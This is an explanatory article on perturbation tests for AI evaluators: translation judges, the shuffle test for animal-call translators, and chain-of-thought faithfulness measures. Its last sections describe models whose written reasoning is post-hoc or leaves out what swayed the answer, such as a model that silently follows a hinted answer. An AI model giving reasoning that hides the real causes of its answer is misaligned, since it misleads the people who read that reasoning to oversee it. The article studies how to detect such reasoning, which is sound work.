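Dinh and Niehues chose these settings using some labelled German translations, then used them unchanged for Czech. They likewise chose settings using Chinese and used them for Japanese. On Czech and Japanese, the method did about as well as, or better than, a system trained on labelled translations in other languages. They also report that it found more gender and word-meaning errors than the trained system. But it examines only words in the output, so it can't find a missing phrase such as the birthday in the zoo's offer.

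### Why a stable translation can still be wrong

If "Quelle" had stayed the same no matter which other word was replaced, Dinh and Niehues' method would have marked it as correct. A word that stays the same shows that the translator's choice doesn't depend on irrelevant details, but the choice could still be wrong.

Checking that the translation changes when the meaning does can help, but the change has to be in the right place. Dinh and Niehues test for gender errors with sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". In German, the doctor should be "die Ärztin", the feminine form. Suppose a translator writes the masculine "der Arzt" both here and when "him" replaces "her". The German pronoun still changes from "ihr" to "ihm", so the two outputs differ and a test for pathological invariance misses the error. To catch it, the tester would have to check the word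 for "doctor" specifically.

A translator that always rendered "Tuesday" as the German word for Thursday would be harder to catch, because its sentences would keep their structure, "a meeting on Tuesday morning" would have the same translation everywhere, and replacing "Tuesday" with "Monday" would still change the output. The mistake is consistent, like swapping > and < in Lean. A dictionary entry for "Tuesday" would reveal it, but most mistakes in tone or idiom have no such simple check.

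### Testing a language model as judge

When a language model gives the verdict, a tester can perturb what the judge reads and see whether its answers change as they should. Clark and Katz did this with formulas in logic. Haznitrama and Oh did it with their judges of translated dialogue, which answer about 16 yes-or-no questions per translation. They used four tests:

- *Input dropout* removes the evidence that a question depends on. The judge should no longer answer "yes".
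- *Meaning-preserving rewording* changes only the wording of a question. The answer should stay the same.
- *Polarity inversion* turns a question around, for example from "Is the translation polite?" to "Is the translation impolite?" The answer should change.
- *Planted violations* edit the translation so that it breaks one requirement. The answer to that question should change and the others should not.

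All three judges passed the first test. The table gives the results of the others.

| Judge | Answers that changed after rewording | Loss of accuracy after inversion | Planted violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 6.1 points | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 23.7 points | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.7% | 58.0 points | 81% |

DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 38.6% when the questions were inverted, which suggests that it tends to answer "yes" whatever the question. Haznitrama and Oh therefore rejected it as their main judge and chose Gemini. However, the evaluation itself contains no inverted questions, and DeepSeek found as many planted violations as Gemini did, so this weakness may matter less for judging translations than the inversion test implies. Gemini's judgments also call for caution, because it missed about one in five planted violations.

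Haznitrama and Oh also asked eleven native speakers of the target languages to answer the same questions, and the speakers' answers agreed with Gemini's 75.4% of the time. This agreement is only weak evidence about whether the translations were faithful, because the speakers did not see the source text. Haznitrama and Oh could not find people fluent in both languages for every pair.

The paper concludes that judges become less reliable as the questions move from literal meaning to social conventions. The share of planted violations that the judges found supports this, but the human answers support it only in some languages. Their agreement with Gemini fell from 84% to 70% in Bengali and from 76% to 67% in Indonesian, but stayed at 88% in Arabic and rose from 73% to 79% in Korean.

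Some translation mistakes can be seen only by reading several sentences together. Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026), in *MetaDocEval*, edited machine translations of English documents into French, Spanish and German, and checked whether eight automatic scoring methods preferred the unedited version. Random guessing would pick the unedited version 50% of the time. One of the methods, GEMBA-MQM, uses a language model as judge, here GPT-4o mini.

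When the edit removed whole sentences, GEMBA-MQM scored the complete translation higher about 90% of the time if it read one sentence at a time. The rate was 93% at three sentences at a time but 75% at nine, probably because the correct sentences around the gap outweighed the omission. When the edit replaced conjunctions with near-synonyms in French, GEMBA-MQM scored the unedited version higher only 36% of the time at nine sentences at a time. Dahan and colleagues used a smaller model than GEMBA-MQM's developers recommend, so a stronger model might do better.

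The scoring methods also penalized a harmless edit, splitting a sentence at a comma between two complete clauses. CometKiwi, a trained scoring model that uses no reference translation, scored the unsplit version higher in 68% of cases when given one sentence at a time and in 85% when given longer passages. A tester using it could mistake a change of punctuation for a loss of meaning.

Having a reference answer did not solve the problem. In one set of edits, Dahan and colleagues replaced a repeated word with a synonym, so that a French text used "crise" for an economic crisis and later switched to "tourmente". Methods that compare a translation only with a reference scored the original higher in roughly 80% of cases, even when they were given one sentence at a time and the inconsistency could not be detected. The original word appeared in the reference in 56% of cases and the synonym in only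 4.5%, so the higher scores mostly reflected words that matched the reference.

Some of these edits may also not have made the translations worse. Many writers vary their words on purpose, and "tourmente" may be a good choice in its context. Dahan and colleagues had people check that the edited sentences were acceptable on their own, but this doesn't show that the edits made the document as a whole worse. If a judge prefers the original only half the time, it may have failed to detect the damage, or the edits may not have done any.

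## Shuffling the order of translated segments

Testers can't change one word in a whale's call and say how the translation should change, because nobody knows whether the call contains words. They do know the order of the calls, and *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) uses that order in a test called ShufflEval. The test translates each turn of a conversation separately, shuffles the translations, and asks a language model whether the original or the shuffled order makes more sense. If the turns follow from one another and the translations are faithful, the model should usually choose the original order.

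The tester shuffles the outputs. Shuffling the calls before translation would produce the same text, because the translator handles each turn alone.

### How to calculate the score

Suppose a recording has n turns, x₁ to xₙ, and f is the translator. For a random reordering π, the judge compares two texts:

- f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ)
- f(x_π(1)), f(x_π(2)), …, f(x_π(n))

The score is the probability that the judge picks the first text. Paradise and colleagues estimate it with ten reorderings. They show the judge each pair twice, changing which text comes first, because some language models favour whatever they read first. If aᵢ is 1 when the judge picks the original order listed first, and bᵢ is 1 when it picks the original order listed second, the score is

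S = (a₁ + b₁ + a₂ + b₂ + … + a₁₀ + b₁₀)/20

For example, the judge might pick the original order both times for six of the reorderings, once for three of them, and never for the remaining one. The score would then be (12 + 3 + 0)/20 = 0.75. A judge that always picked the first text would give every translator 0.5.

The test rests on four assumptions:

- The turns depend on one another, so that some orders make more sense than others.
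- The translator sees each turn without the others, and without knowing its position.
- The translation keeps the order in time of the source.
- The judge can recognise a sensible order in this kind of conversation.

The second assumption rules out invented stories. A language model that receives a whole conversation can write something coherent that has nothing to do with it. Paradise and colleagues give the example of an encyclopedia article in Santali, a language of India and neighbouring countries, about a disused railway line in Patna. Given six paragraphs at once, GPT-3.5 wrote about indigenous people and wild animals throughout. When it translated the paragraphs one at a time, its output included a piece on forest fires, a history of an uprising, and the fable of the crow and the water pot, which make little sense together in any order.

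### Why unrelated translations score 0.5

Suppose a translator ignores the calls and writes a random sentence about the sea for each turn. These sentences are *exchangeable*, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The judge sees them in their original order and in a shuffled order but can't tell which is which, so it picks the original half the time on average. This is true however fluent the sentences are, and whatever kind of order the judge prefers.

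On a single recording, though, an unrelated translator can get any score. If the judge ranks orders consistently from most to least sensible, the original order is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in a ranking with its ten shuffled versions. Each score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 is then equally likely, so the translator gets a perfect score on one recording in eleven, on average. Adding more shuffles of the same recording hardly helps, because they are all compared with the same original order. Adding recordings does help, and over 100 of them the unrelated translator's average would usually fall between 0.44 and 0.56.

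### What can raise the score

An average clearly above 0.5 shows that the outputs were not exchangeable, so the translations carry some information about the order of the turns. That information may have little to do with meaning. For example, a whale's calls get fainter as it swims away from the microphone, so a translator that turned loud calls into greetings and faint ones into farewells would score well on this test without capturing what the calls mean.

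Paradise and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. If every turn began with a running number, a translator that could translate only the numbers could get a perfect score. They reply that anyone who read the translations would notice. That is true of bare numbers, but other partial translators would be harder to spot. Suppose a translator recognises only greetings and farewells and invents a fluent sentence for everything else. In a six-turn conversation that starts with a greeting and ends with a farewell, only one reordering in 30 leaves both in place. If the judge always prefers the text with the greeting first and the farewell last, and guesses when both texts have them there, the translator scores 1 − 1/60, or about 0.98, even though it invented four of the six translations.

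A perfect translator can also get a low score on this test. If a bird gives the same alarm call six times, the faithful translation is the same sentence six times. Shuffling the sentences then changes nothing, so the score is 0.5. A low score therefore doesn't prove a fault, unlike a mismatch with Lean's verdict when the tester knows which inputs are valid.

The judge never sees the source, and the test uses only the order of its segments. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that no such procedure can establish whether a translation is faithful. A reader can judge fluency from the output alone, but a fluent sentence may leave something out, change a name or reverse who did what to whom, and the reader may have no way to tell.

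The railway article shows how this can happen even with a good translator. Paradise and colleagues print two translations of it by GPT-5, and both are about the railway. In one, the railway minister took up the renewal of the line in 1962–63. In the other, he had two new roads laid because of a political movement near the border. At least one of these must be wrong. The test only moves whole paragraphs, so a mistake inside one has little effect on which order looks best.

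### The experiments with human and invented languages

Paradise and colleagues had no animal translator to test, so they used languages for which English texts exist. They chose ten languages with small Wikipedias and took the first six paragraphs of ten articles in each. Fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, translated the articles one paragraph at a time. GPT-5 judged the order of the translated paragraphs. Separately, GPT-4 scored each translation from 0 to 100 on how well it matched the English version of the article.

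To choose the judge, they first tested the models on untranslated English paragraphs. GPT-5 picked the original order 96% of the time and GPT-3.5 61%. They excluded one small model because it chose the text shown first 99.9% of the time. A faithful translation of an encyclopedia article can therefore be expected to score at most about 96%. The maximum for whale calls may be much lower, and measuring it would require a faithful translation. A whale-call translator that scored 60% might be poor, or it might be a good translator of conversations that have little order.

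Across the 1,500 combinations of article and model, the correlation between the shuffle score and the comparison with English was 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Averaging the scores by model raised the correlation to 0.96, and averaging by language raised it to 0.86.

The second experiment used ten languages that GPT-5 had invented to be as unlike human ones as possible. The speakers of one, Sidiku, are groups of stone shards that talk by making the ground vibrate. GPT-5 also wrote ten texts in each language, with English translations. Here the correlation was 0.78 by model and 0.94 by language. The translators had to read a description of the language and its speakers that was 67,000 to 88,000 characters long, so two of the fifteen models could not take part. A translator of whale calls would have no such description. GPT-5 also translated the languages it had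 invented and judged the results.

### Why averages agree better than single scores

Paradise and colleagues suggest that averaging over articles removes noise. Ten shuffles give only a rough estimate, and the English articles are often not translations of the originals, so a faithful translation may match them poorly. Suppose that each score is the model's true quality plus random noise, and that the noise in the two scores is independent and equally large. Averaging over 100 articles would then raise a single-article correlation of 0.54 to about 0.99.

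The 0.96 is therefore compatible with a test that works rather badly on any one translation. With a correlation of 0.54, the shuffle score accounts for only 29% of the variation in the other score (0.54² = 0.29). Shuffle scores averaged over 100 articles could help a lot in choosing between two models, but a single score is much less useful for deciding whether to trust a particular translation.

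The averages also cover only 13 models, so a correlation of 0.78 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.93. All the models came from one company and ranged from weak to very strong, so almost any reasonable test would put them in roughly the right order. Some models may also have reproduced an English article from their training data instead of translating the original. Paradise and colleagues used only articles created after 1 June 2024, but the English versions could be older. A reproduced article would score high on both measures and make them seem to agree more than they do.

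The comparison score also has a weakness, because GPT-4 saw the English article and the translation but not the original. The score therefore measured agreement with a reference rather than faithfulness to the source. Gain and colleagues criticise this kind of measure. The experiments show that two tests that leave out the source's content tend to agree on average.

Even so, a test that ignores order can do worse. When the models translated whole articles and a language model judged the translations without comparing them with the English, GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-5. More than 94% of each model's translations scored at least 90 out of 100. Many of these plausible translations by GPT-4o-mini scored 0 when GPT-4 compared them with the English article.

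### What the learning bound guarantees

Paradise and colleagues also ask whether someone could learn to translate from recordings alone, without experiments on animals. They imagine a finite set F of possible translators and a loss between 0 and 1 that measures how badly a translator does on a recording. One minus the shuffle score would be such a loss. The learner collects m random recordings and picks the translator with the lowest average loss on them. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected loss on new recordings is then at most

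opt + √(2 ln(|F|/δ)/m)

Here opt is the lowest expected loss of any translator in F, and |F| is the number of translators in F.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. The average of m independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by more than η with probability at most e^(−2mη²), and the same bound holds for falling below it by more than η. If η is √(ln(|F|/δ)/(2m)), this bound equals δ/|F| for each translator. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the best translator appears at most η worse than it is, and every other translator appears at most η better than it is. The learner's choice is then at most 2η worse than the best translator, and 2η is the square root in the formula.

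The number of recordings this requires depends on how complicated the translators are. If 1,000 bits are enough to specify any translator in F, about 140,000 recordings guarantee, with 99% probability, a loss within 0.1 of the best. For a neural network with 5 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the figure is about 11 trillion. Large networks often learn from far less data than such bounds require, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

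A corollary compares the costs of recordings and experiments. If one experiment costs as much as 1,000 recordings, a tenth of the budget for 100 experiments pays for 10,000 recordings. The theorem limits how far a learner using only those recordings falls short of the best translator in F. Paradise and colleagues list exceptions where interaction may still be especially useful, such as fine distinctions between meanings and situations that rarely occur in the recordings.

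The theorem guarantees that a translator with a low loss on the recordings will also have a low loss on new ones, but not that it is faithful. If all conversations began with greetings and ended with farewells, the translator that recognises only those would have a loss of about 0.02 on both old and new recordings. A faithful translator would have a loss of 0.04 if the judge recognised the right order 96% of the time, as GPT-5 did with English articles, so given enough recordings, the learner would choose the unfaithful translator.

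### When plausible translations have to be right

A low loss would be evidence of faithfulness if unfaithful translators could not achieve it. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) studies when something like this is true. It defines the right translation as the one a "mermaid" fluent in both English and the animals' language would give. The learner has recordings and a language model that estimates how plausible an English text is, but no parallel texts. The learner chooses the translator whose outputs are most plausible overall.

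The paper illustrates the idea with three Welsh sentences about which animals eat which: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". The English sentences are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small crustaceans). "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only sharks eat their own kind in the English sentences, so the repeated word "siarc" is "shark". Sharks also eat salmon, so "eog" must be "salmon", and salmon eat herring, so "bennog" must be "herring".

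Without the sentence about sharks eating sharks, the puzzle has two solutions. In the other two Welsh sentences, one animal eats a second, which eats a third. The three animals could be sharks, salmon and herring, or salmon, herring and mysidacea, and repeating the same two sentences would not show which is right.

Goldwasser and colleagues turn this into a theorem about random networks of facts. The source language has names for r things, English has names for n, and each English name is linked to d others on average. The agreement α is 1 if the two languages record the same facts about the things they share, and close to 0 if their facts are almost unrelated. With m source sentences, the share of sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is, with 99% probability, at most a constant times

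log n/(α²d) + (1/α)√(r log n/m)

Collecting more sentences shrinks the second term but not the first, which comes from puzzles with more than one solution. The first term becomes small only if the languages record many facts about each thing or have a lot in common. If the agreement falls by half, keeping the first term the same requires four times as many facts about each thing.

In this model, plausible translations are mostly faithful if the language is rich enough, which gives some support to tests such as ShufflEval that also reward plausible output. But Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the right translator is among the candidates, and they stress that their models are not meant to describe natural language accurately. Nobody knows the values of d and α for whales. If whales have few things to communicate, or if most of these are unlike anything in English text, the first term could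 stay large however many recordings researchers make. A rule that swaps meanings without making the English less plausible would also go unnoticed, like the consistent mistakes in Lean.

The paper also contains the idea behind the shuffle test. Its language model assigned almost the same probability to two opening turns, one about orcas and the reef, the other about a mother and the ocean basin. The model assigned the reply "At the reef, there were a lot of sea turtles" a probability about 10,000 times as high after the first turn as after the second.

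### What recordings of real animals show so far

In November 2026, Euronews' *Can AI help us talk to animals?* still described translating animal language as a distant prospect. Sperm whales communicate in *codas*, short series of clicks. The linguist Gašper Beguš and his colleagues have found patterns in codas that resemble human vowels. But they write, in a passage SoylentNews quotes, that the meanings of codas "have not been established". Beguš hopes to understand about 20 expressions by 2031.

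ShufflEval assumes that turns depend on each other, which researchers can check from the raw calls without a translator. A translator that works turn by turn can't add information about the order. So if no program can tell the real order of the calls from a shuffled one, every translation will score 0.5 on average, including a faithful one. *GmSLM* (2025), which presents a language model of marmoset calls, includes a test of this kind. It joins the first half of one six-call sequence to the second half of another and checks whether the model assigns higher probability to the real sequences.

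In *Rhythm of the Deep*, Sinha and Chavan (2026) sorted 1,952 sperm whale codas into 32 groups by sound and tried to predict the group of the next coda. Identifying one of 32 equally likely groups takes 5 bits of information, and knowing the previous coda improved the prediction by 2.6 bits, so neighbouring codas in these recordings are clearly related. Some of this may be repetition, which makes the next coda easier to predict but doesn't help a judge tell the original order from a shuffled one. Knowing the coda before the previous one added another 0.18 bits, but this gain fell to 0.03 bits when Sinha and Chavan allowed for runs of the same group, on a slightly different set of codas.

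*Music of the Deep* (2026) reports a gain of 0.09 bits from the second coda back, compared with 0.001 bits from the corresponding unit in Bach's violin music. The gain was not statistically significant across four independent groups of recordings (p = 0.0625), mainly because there were so few groups. With four groups, a one-sided sign test cannot give a p-value below 1/16, or 0.0625. Music also shows that sounds can follow a regular order without containing anything to translate.

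It isn't clear what should count as a turn either. Sinha and Chavan's recordings had no reliable information about which whale was calling, and it wasn't known whether successive codas belonged to one exchange. Sinha and Chavan started a new group after any gap of more than eight seconds. If two whales were holding separate conversations near the same microphone, a faithful translation of the mixture might not make much sense in any order.

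Many animals also produce sequences too short for the test. With two different turns, half of all random reorderings change nothing, so even a perfect translator and a perfect judge can't average more than 0.75. With three turns the limit is 0.92, and a single call can't be shuffled. Short sequences make another task easier. *On the feasibility of dependency parsing of non-human sequences* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, Hobaiter and colleagues, 2026) considers programs that identify which elements of a sequence are linked when nobody knows the right answer. If all structures are equally likely, a program that guesses gets an average of 2/n of the links right in a sequence of n elements. This comes to more than 79% for chimpanzee calls and gestures, compared with about 13% for human sentences. Any program that does better than guessing must therefore be fairly accurate on chimpanzees. But most of that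 accuracy comes from short sequences having few possible structures, and a correct structure still doesn't show what the sequence means.

The established way to investigate what animal calls mean is to play recorded calls to animals and watch how they react. Pilcher (2026), in *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals*, describes how Laela Sayigh's team identified 20 whistles that several bottlenose dolphins in Florida share, then played recordings underwater while drones filmed the response. Such experiments can harm the animals, which is one reason Paradise and colleagues want to avoid them. They cite studies in which sperm whales broke off feeding dives when they heard killer whales, and song sparrows raised about 40% fewer young after repeatedly hearing predators.

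Unlike the shuffle test, a reaction links a call to something outside the conversation, though it doesn't settle the call's full meaning. Sayigh's team has also recorded more than 250 *signature whistles*, which dolphins use much as people use names. Researchers could check a translator against these. If it translated a known dolphin's signature whistle as a remark about fish, it would be wrong, however well its translations fitted together. This check wouldn't cover other whistles, which according to Pilcher make up about half of those produced by free-swimming dolphins.

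## Perturbing the steps of a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. People may read it to decide whether to trust the answer, so they need to know whether it is faithful. Unlike a translation, written reasoning is faithful if it describes what produced the model's answer, whether or not the argument is correct. A correct argument that played no part in the answer is therefore unfaithful.

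A tester can change a model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes, even though nobody can read the computation inside the model as they would read a source text. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer, because the test only compares two answers from the same model.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of test. In one example, the model had to work out what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. It multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues then changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

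They describe this as choosing the option closest to the result, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. If the model had chosen the closest option, it would have repeated its original answer, and the test would not have shown that the answer depended on the changed figure.

### Four ways to edit the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, with an average length of four sentences, and edited them in four ways:

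- *Early answering* cuts the reasoning off after a given sentence and asks for the answer. If the answer is already the final one, the remaining sentences may be *post-hoc*, written after the model had settled on its answer.
- *Adding mistakes* replaces one sentence with a wrong version and lets the model write the rest. This also looks for post-hoc reasoning.
- *Filler tokens* replaces all the reasoning with dots. If the dots improve accuracy, the model may be using the extra computation for steps it doesn't write down.
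- *Paraphrasing* rewords the beginning and lets the model write the rest. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information that a reader can't see.

The dots didn't improve accuracy and paraphrasing hardly changed it, so Lanham and colleagues found no sign of hidden computation or coded wording. Results on the other two tests varied widely between tasks. In the table, a score of 0 means the edit never changed the answer, and higher scores mean the answer depended more on the reasoning.

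| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% / 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% / 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% / 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% / 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% / 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% / 84% |
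| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% / 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% / 96% |

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% on the three science sets. An answer can depend on reasoning that doesn't improve it. On LogiQA, for example, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except AQuA.

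Larger models often depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the largest model. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a larger model can often answer confidently without writing out any reasoning. These rates describe models from 2023.

### What the test assumes

The inference from these edits has three premises:

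1. If the answer depends on a step, changing the step changes the answer.
2. The edit changes only that step.
3. The edited text is ordinary enough for the model to treat it as its own.
4. Therefore, the answer depends on the step if it changes after the edit, and does not depend on it otherwise.

Deleting a redundant step may leave the answer unchanged even if the model used that step. If a tester deletes the sentence "30% own at least one television", the model will probably still answer 7.2%, because the question and the later calculation both contain the 30% figure. The unchanged answer shows that the model could answer without the sentence, but the model may still have used it when it wrote the calculation.

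A capable model can do without many sentences because it can work them out again. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, show how badly this can mislead a tester. They used FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of model reasoning that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Its score removes each of the T steps in turn and averages the change in the probability of the model's answer a:

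(1/T) · Σᵢ |P(a | all steps) − P(a | all steps except i)|

The score, which is supposed to be higher for faithful reasoning, ranked a faithful text above an unfaithful one only 35% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Among correct answers, the average was 0.230 for faithful reasoning and 0.405 for post-hoc reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can re-derive a missing step, while an argument built around a predetermined answer fails without it.

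Human labels are an uncertain standard, though, because the annotators couldn't see inside the models either. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators may have judged the reasoning partly by whether the answer was correct. Labeling the reasoning unfaithful whenever the answer was wrong matched the human labels at least as well as any automatic score in their study, except a language model acting as judge.

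A model can also correct an added mistake. After "20% of those own at least four", it might write "that should be 24%" and reach 7.2% again. The test would count this as ignoring the reasoning, even though the model had to take the sentence into account to correct it. A tester who reads the continuation can spot an explicit correction. But if the model goes back to 24% without comment, the tester can't tell from the text whether it corrected the mistake or ignored the sentence.

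Some edits don't introduce a mistake. Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80% of their edits were plausible mistakes, so up to 20% may have given the model no reason to change its answer.

An edit can also change the answer because the edited text is unfamiliar to the model, rather than because the missing content mattered. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, warn that the answer's probability may fall for this reason when the reasoning stops halfway. Replacing the reasoning with dots has the same problem. Taking the replacement text from the model itself should help, since text that a model has sampled is less likely to be unfamiliar to it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, use repeated resampling to measure how resilient a sentence is.

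### Do these tests measure only self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs without examining the computation behind them. A model could produce its answers and its explanations through separate internal processes, and the two could still agree. Self-consistency is therefore necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

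They compared eight existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, using 100 examples per task. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of LLaMA 2-7B's explanations rated as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. The answers of GPT-2, an old model, never changed, so it scored 0% on early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes, but 100% on paraphrasing, where an unchanged answer counts as a sign of faithfulness. Some disagreement is expected, because Lanham and colleagues designed their tests to find different faults, but it means that a single score can't measure faithfulness in general.

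The objection is weaker for reasoning that comes before the answer. The model processes this text when it produces the answer, so the text can help cause the answer. If a tester edits only one ordinary-looking sentence and the answer changes as a result, the tester has found a causal effect, not just agreement between two outputs.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes this distinction explicit. A program works out which decision the intermediate text implies and checks whether the model made that decision. The text and the decision may agree only because the model reached the same decision by a shortcut from the question. The stricter test therefore edits the text and requires the model's new decision to match what the edited text implies. In the television example, changing 24% to 20% should lead to 6%, and a model whose answer changed only because the text was odd would be unlikely to give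 that figure.

### Reasoning that leaves out a cause

Even when an answer depends on a model's reasoning, the reasoning may leave out something else that influenced the answer. In an example from Angdembay and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered E to an algebra problem, but when the prompt suggested B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the suggestion. If the model stopped answering B once a tester removed the derivation, that would show that the answer depends on the derivation, but someone who read only the derivation still wouldn't learn that a suggestion prompted it.

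Zaman and Srivastava examine cases like this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), where a hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. They replace the reasoning with "..." and count the original reasoning as faithful if the answer changes again. Angdembay and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that unmentioned hints still influence the answer through the reasoning. Such reasoning is faithful if the answer only has to depend on it, but not if it has to disclose everything that influenced the answer.

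Editing a model's reasoning can't reveal a cause that the reasoning leaves out. A tester can look for one by editing the question instead, for example by removing a hint, but has to suspect the hint first. Answers can also change by chance. Angdembay and colleagues collected problems that a model got wrong without a hint and right with one. When they asked again without the hint, the model solved 59% of these problems, so the hint may have had nothing to do with many of the changed answers.

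### Testing the tests

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) treats all current measures of faithfulness as proxies, because nobody can check them against a reliable record of a model's underlying reasoning. It studies how far the measures agree when researchers optimise a model for them. Agreement is useful to know about, but it doesn't establish that any of the measures is correct.

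Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tried to create cases where they knew which explanation was faithful. They altered one copy of a model so that it treated Rihanna as a researcher and another so that it treated her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher.

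The table shows how often four tests did so, first for Qwen 2.5 7B and then for Gemma 2 9B. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test | Checking facts | Analogies | Counting objects | Several-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 75.2 / 41.6 | 50.1 / 30.0 | 46.8 / 28.6 | 49.0 / 46.5 |
| Filler tokens | 82.4 / 28.0 | 55.4 / 55.1 | 43.2 / 26.6 | 51.5 / 47.0 |
| Adding mistakes | 49.3 / 40.5 | 58.0 / 59.9 | 57.9 / 41.7 | 44.0 / 55.0 |
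| Paraphrasing | 56.1 / 56.3 | 56.1 / 50.9 | 60.9 / 58.1 | 51.0 / 53.5 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable, but it beat chance by a statistically significant margin in only five of the eight cases. Filler tokens did very well on fact-checking with Qwen but very badly with Gemma. *CASE* (2026), which tries to make reasoning more faithful, uses filler tokens and early answering as its main perturbation measures and cites Zaman and Srivastava as evidence that these measures are reliable. The scores in the table give that choice only mixed support.

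These results depend on whether the alterations to the models worked. Zaman and Srivastava made most of them by stating the new fact in the prompt. They then checked whether each altered model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. For analogies, this happened less than half the time, so the analogy scores may be weak evidence about the tests.

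The scores in the table come from changes in the answer's probability. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, the score for filler tokens on fact-checking with Qwen fell from 82.4% to 0.8%. This yes-or-no result is usually the same for both explanations, and a tie counted as a failure. The 0.8% therefore reflects frequent ties, not a tendency to rate the unfaithful explanation as more faithful.

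### Reasoning in eight languages

In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models depend more on their reasoning when they can't recall the answer. Models are trained on much less text in some languages than in others, so they should recall fewer facts in the languages with less text. The researchers gave four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. The questions covered eight subjects. Four of them, including medicine and world religions, mainly require knowledge, and the other four require mathematics or logic.

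Resck and colleagues adapted the four edits that Lanham and colleagues had used. They kept only the first third of the reasoning, replaced every character with a dot, replaced one word with its opposite, or paraphrased the first three quarters and let the model finish. A larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, made the one-word changes and the paraphrases. The researchers then measured how much each edit lowered the probability of the model's original answer.

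If z is the probability of the answer before the edit and z′ the probability afterwards, their main measure is

Δ log p = log z − log z′

The difference in log-probabilities measures relative change. A fall from 0.9 to 0.09 and a fall from 0.5 to 0.05 both give 2.3, while plain subtraction gives 0.81 and 0.45. Plain subtraction can never give more than the starting probability z, which was lower in languages with less text, averaging 0.99 in English and 0.93 in Yoruba. Recording only whether the answer changed would miss smaller falls. But a few very large falls can dominate an average of logarithms. Resck and colleagues cut off log-probabilities at −25, so one answer whose log-probability fell by 25 would count as much as 100 answers whose log-probabilities each fell by 0.25.

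The table shows how the average Δ log p changed with each tenfold increase in the amount of text available in a language. A negative number means the answers depended more on the reasoning in languages with less text.

| Edit | Knowledge subjects | Mathematics and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first third | −0.08 | +0.24 |
| Replace with dots | −0.15 | +0.08 |
| Change one word | −0.16 | +0.01 |
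| Paraphrase | −0.22 | −0.03 |

For knowledge subjects, the trend was statistically significant for every edit except the first. Resck and colleagues explain that a model can recall a fact in English and so ignore a mistake in the reasoning, but it has to work out a calculation in any language. A comparison of individual questions supports this. Among knowledge questions that a model had answered in both English and Yoruba, changing one word changed only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in 9. For mathematics and logic, the figures were 73 and 40.

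For knowledge subjects, a one-word mistake affected 4% of the answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. An answer counts as affected if Δ log p is above 0.01, which means its probability fell by about 1% or more, even if the answer itself stayed the same. In world religions, the mistake changed about 2% of the answers in English and 10% in Yoruba.

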